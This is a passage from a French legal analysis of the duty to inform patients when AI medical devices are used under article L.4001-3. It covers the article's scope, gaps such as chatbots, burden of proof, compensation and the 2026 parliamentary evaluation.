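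Some patients are users in the ordinary sense, such as a person with diabetes who operates a device that recommends insulin doses, even though a doctor chose it. Morlet-Haïdara's reading seems too narrow to me for such devices, but it remains the better one for a scanner or laboratory program that the patient never touches.

A more general reply is that patients can receive the explanation through their doctor. The designer explains the program to the doctor, who must then inform the patient under the general duty and, where L.4001-3 requires it, pass on the interpretation. Bernelin and Desmoulin-Canselier likewise distinguish between doctors, who need to know a tool's possibilities and limits, and patients, who need to know whether the doctor used it and, where relevant, to consent to the use of their data. Few patients want a technical explanation of neural networks, and a doctor can relate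 the result to the patient's own symptoms.

This arrangement is sensible, but it depends on the doctor understanding the program. Uzan told deputies that the vast majority of doctors would be unable to explain to patients how an algorithm works, because nobody had trained them to. He wanted better instructions from the makers. Morlet-Haïdara also finds it "delicate" to place the burden of explanation on carers. If the doctor cannot explain, paragraph III does not entitle the patient to an explanation from the designer.

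Her last objection is that some models are too opaque to explain. A program that has learned from a million images may contain millions of numerical settings, and an engineer can read them all and still be unable to explain why the program marked a particular shadow. Gruson's answer at the 2019 hearing was that he did not really know how his car worked, but could tell when it had stopped working. The comparison is weak for diagnosis, because a driver notices a breakdown at once, while a doctor may not learn for months that a program missed a tumour. It works better for Gruson's review panels, which can detect failure across many files without understanding its cause.

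The seriousness of the objection depends on what the designer must explain. Bernelin and Desmoulin-Canselier describe a debate among lawyers about the same question under the GDPR. An explanation can cover the general logic of a system, such as its criteria and decision rules, or the reasons for one decision, such as the weight the system gave each factor in a person's case. Paragraph III refers to the "functioning" of the processing, which fits the general kind of explanation better. Théard-Jallu goes somewhat further and thinks the maker must be able to explain the machine's decision process.

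On the general reading, the designer of an opaque program can still describe the data the program learned from, how well it performed in tests and for which patients it is unreliable. The doctor could then tell a patient, "This program misses some small tumours, and I can't tell you why it marked this spot, so I want a second scan." The designer would arguably have complied with paragraph III. The patient would know how far to trust the result but would not get the reason for it, which Morlet-Haïdara considers necessary.

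## Which uses escape the article, and what happens when it is breached?

Article L.4001-3 does not cover a use of software that fails any of the conditions in paragraph I (an act of care, a medical device, an algorithm that learned from massive data). The patient then has to rely on the older duty to inform in article L.1111-2 or on data protection law.

### Four uses tested against the wording

| Use | Does L.4001-3 apply? | Does the general duty to inform apply? |
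|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software trained on massive data | Yes | Yes, to the examination and, on Morlet-Haïdara's reading, to the software |
| Rule-based dose calculator | No, because its algorithm did not learn from data | Yes, to the drug and its risks, but hardly to the arithmetic |
| General chatbot that a doctor consults | No, because its maker does not intend it for a medical purpose | Yes, to the treatment, and arguably to the chatbot |
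| Hospital scheduling tool | No, because it serves no act of care and is generally not a medical device | Not to the tool, though the doctor must still explain how urgent the treatment is |

The diagnostic program is the easy case, because Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide by the law firm Fréget Glaser et Associés, notes that such tools typically count as medical devices. This applies whether the hospital bought the program or built it. EU law lets hospitals make their own devices when no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs, and these are still medical devices.

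The calculator is harder to exclude than it looks. Chambers classes drug dosage calculators as medical devices, so only the learning condition keeps a rule-based one outside the article. But suppose statisticians derive a formula for heart-attack risk from the records of 200,000 patients, and a doctor's calculator applies it. The formula is now fixed, but so are many neural networks once they are on sale. The wording could therefore cover many ordinary risk scores, which few doctors would think of as AI.

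Chatbots are the most serious gap, because a chatbot does not become a medical device when a doctor asks it about a dose. This kind of use is common. *Questionnements (éthiques) sur l'intelligence artificielle en santé*, a workshop briefing from the regional ethics body ERE Occitanie, cites a 2025 survey at Nancy's university hospital in which one professional in five used AI systems. ChatGPT accounted for 60% of this use, often without training or safeguards. The briefing adds that the 2021 law requires both, but L.4001-3 mentions neither and does not cover ChatGPT.

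Renner and colleagues explain that when a hospital adapts a general model for a medical use its provider did not intend, the adapted model can be a medical device made in-house. L.4001-3 would then apply to it. A doctor who types the same question into the public version does not have to tell the patient under the article, although nobody has tested that version for this use and the patient arguably has more reason to want to know.

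Morlet-Haïdara reads L.1111-2 as already requiring doctors to mention AI used as a tool of care, and this reading would logically extend to the chatbot. Patients do not expect to hear about every textbook their doctor consults, so a doctor could reasonably argue against having to mention a chatbot used to check a fact. That argument is much weaker when the chatbot has in effect chosen the treatment. If the doctor enters the patient's personal data, the GDPR also requires a notice, and professional secrecy still applies.

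The purpose of a scheduling tool matters more than its name. Renner and colleagues leave staff rosters out of their guidance but include tools that organise the flow of patients through operating theatres and emergency departments, because these affect care directly. Most such tools would still fall outside L.4001-3. The article might cover one that ranks patients by their predicted risk of deterioration, since its maker could well intend it for a medical purpose.

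Morlet-Haïdara remarks that most medical AI systems are medical devices. This may be true of the products that companies sell to hospitals, but it is weak evidence of how often doctors use AI that is not a device.

### The ministerial order

The health minister's order under paragraph IV could specify whether risk scores count, how much data is "massive" and whether image-sharpening software needs a notice. It could not extend the duty to the chatbot, because an order cannot remove the medical-device condition that Parliament put in the law.

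In February 2026, four and a half years after the law, Renner and colleagues reported that the implementing texts were still in preparation and strongly encouraged professionals to anticipate them. The official summary of Parliament's evaluation of the law, from June 2026, does not mention the order, so it is uncertain whether the minister had issued it by December 2026.

Without a ministerial order, a hospital could argue that the duty is not yet in force. Under article 1 of the French Civil Code, a legal provision that cannot be carried out without implementing measures takes effect only when those measures do. Paragraph IV gives this argument some support, because it provides for the minister to establish which devices paragraph I covers.

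The better view is that the duty already applies, at least in clear cases. Paragraph I defines the devices it covers, and a radiologist can see without an order that a program trained on a million mammograms meets the definition. The Haute Autorité de santé and the CNIL list the duty among professionals' current obligations, and AP-HP tells its staff the same. The missing order matters more in borderline cases, where a doctor who guessed wrongly about whether the duty covered a risk score could fairly say that the state had never clarified the point.

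### Who must prove that the patient was told?

Théard-Jallu told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the article "contains no sanction in itself", but that the existing rules on medical liability and personal data still apply. Renner and colleagues agree that no special liability regime exists for professionals who use AI.

Chambers states that patients must prove both a breach of duty and that it caused their harm. That is the general rule for medical fault, but under L.1111-2 the professional or hospital must prove that it informed the patient, and may do so by any means. L.4001-3 contains no such rule, but if it merely confirms part of the general duty to inform, as Morlet-Haïdara argues, the rule in L.1111-2 applies. Even if the two duties are separate, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held in 1997 that anyone under a particular legal duty to inform must prove that they fulfilled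 it.

A signed form is therefore unnecessary, but a doctor with no record at all is in a weak position. Théard-Jallu advises doctors to document what they tell patients and to check their insurance.

The patient's more basic difficulty is finding out that software was used at all. A patient who was not told has little reason to ask, and the medical file may not mention it. Renner and colleagues point out that an uninformed patient also cannot bring a claim against the system's maker. This will matter more under the EU's new product liability directive, which France must transpose by 9 December 2026. According to Chambers, the directive treats software as a product, makes its developer liable even without fault and eases the claimant's burden of proof.

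### Why correct care leaves little to compensate

When a doctor fails to inform a patient, French courts usually compensate the patient for a lost chance to avoid the injury. They estimate the probability that the patient would have avoided it if properly informed, and award that fraction of the damage. If the injury is valued at €50,000 and the probability is 20%, the patient receives €10,000.

Suppose a program reads a scan, the doctor confirms the result, the treatment works, and the patient learns about the program only a year later. The doctor has breached L.4001-3, but the patient has suffered no injury, so compensation set at 20% of the injury would be zero.

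The courts also recognise the harm of being unprepared. In 2010 the Cour de cassation held that a failure to inform causes harm that a judge must compensate, which seemed to allow damages for that failure alone. In 2014 it limited this harm to cases where a risk had materialised, such as a complication for which the patient could not prepare, so a patient whose treatment went well has not suffered it.

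Even a bad outcome may not be enough if the care was competent. A patient who was not told that an operation carries a 5% risk of paralysis can plausibly say they would have refused it. It is much harder to claim that one would have refused a scan because software would help read it, and harder still to show that refusing would have prevented the injury.

But if the care was negligent, the patient can sue over the negligence. Chambers lists over-reliance on AI, lack of training and failure to inform among the possible grounds. In *Usage de l'intelligence artificielle par le médecin* (2026), François Béroujon, an administrative judge, sees no legal revolution. He considers that liability still rests mainly on the doctor's fault, though that fault may become harder to identify. He also holds that the doctor answers to the patient for a defect in the AI, because a contract binds only its parties.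 That is hard to reconcile with Théard-Jallu's assurance that nobody asks doctors to verify the reliability of AI.

A breach of L.4001-3 could make a real difference when the doctor and the program disagreed. Suppose the program marked a fracture, but the doctor dismissed it as a shadow and sent the patient home. If the doctor's reading was reasonable but wrong, the patient may have no claim for negligence. She could still argue that she would have asked for a second opinion had she known about the mark. If there was a 50% chance that she would have asked, and a 60% chance that the second doctor would have found the break in time, she lost a 30% chance of avoiding the damage. Judges estimate such figures more roughly, but the claim is plausible. It depends on the duty to pass on the program's interpretation.

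It is hard to predict how judges will treat such a claim. In their account of the duty to inform, Renner and colleagues cite no court decision applying L.4001-3.

### Discipline and other routes

A patient who has suffered no injury may do better before the medical profession's disciplinary bodies than in the courts that award damages. The code of medical ethics requires doctors to give patients honest, clear and appropriate information, and these bodies can punish a breach without proof of harm. Penalties range from a warning to removal from the register. But patients cannot bring a doctor before these bodies directly for acts performed in the public hospital service. They must persuade an authority such as the medical council to do it, which weakens this route in public hospitals, where much of the AI is used.

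The patient can also complain to the CNIL if the hospital gave no proper notice about personal data. But the CNIL can impose fines only for breaches of data protection law, and a hospital could give a perfect privacy notice while ignoring L.4001-3.

Hospitals also face some pressure from inspections. Since September 2025, the Haute Autorité de santé has included two criteria on AI in its certification of hospitals. Renner and colleagues say that their standard recommendations may serve as a reference in certification, audits and litigation. Ignoring these recommendations is not in itself illegal, but a hospital that does so may have to explain why.

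### The 2026 evaluation and the next bioethics law

The 2021 law required OPECST, Parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices, to assess the law within four years. The office examined its report on 25 June 2026, almost eleven months late. According to OPECST's *Examen du rapport d’information sur l’évaluation de la loi bioéthique de 2021* (2026), the deputy Gérard Leseul, one of the rapporteurs, said that the law's treatment of AI was still at an early stage and that it had only established a right to information about medical devices that contain AI. Another rapporteur, Dominique Voynet, said that AI had taken off after Parliament examined the law and would probably occupy more of the next one.

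Leseul also told the office that professionals increasingly use chatbots to help them make decisions, notably when prescribing. He then set out ethical requirements drawn from the digital ethics committee's work, including that professionals who rely on AI for a diagnosis or treatment decision must say so. Unlike L.4001-3, this requirement covers chatbots, but the rapporteurs did not propose an amendment based on it.

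The official summary by Leseul, Berthet and colleagues (2026), *L’évaluation de l’application de la loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021*, lists their six recommendations on AI, none of which would reword L.4001-3. They cover European technological independence, good practice, training, liability, the evaluation of AI systems and supervision. On liability, the rapporteurs want regular reviews of whether the medical liability rules still suit the technology. On supervision, they want a yearly account of how French authorities enforce the AI Act in health care, which would not necessarily count breaches of the French article. They also ask the government for an overdue report on stocks of eggs and sperm under the same law, but make no similar request for the ministerial order on AI.

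The national ethics committee (CCNE) organised the public consultation, the États généraux de la bioéthique, in the first half of 2026. Its synthesis, *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026), devotes a chapter to digital technology, AI and health. The synthesis reports the debates, not the committee's official position. The panel of thirty citizens was asked about genetic tests and restraint in medicine, not about AI.

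Regional events did take up the subject, including a round table in Nouvelle-Aquitaine on 17 March about how AI affects the relationship between patient and doctor (France Assos Santé, 2026). The briefing from ERE Occitanie goes further than L.4001-3 by stating that professionals must tell patients about AI decision aids before obtaining their consent. This matches the consensus on informing patients early that Morlet-Haïdara reported in 2024, but the briefing was a starting point for discussion, so it does not show what participants concluded.

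Parliament must re-examine the law within seven years of its promulgation, by August 2028. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-François Delfraissy* (2026), the committee's president said it would publish an opinion in November 2026 to guide Parliament. If deputies then want the duty to cover chatbots, they could start from Berta's amendment of June 2020, which did not require the algorithm to be part of a medical device.
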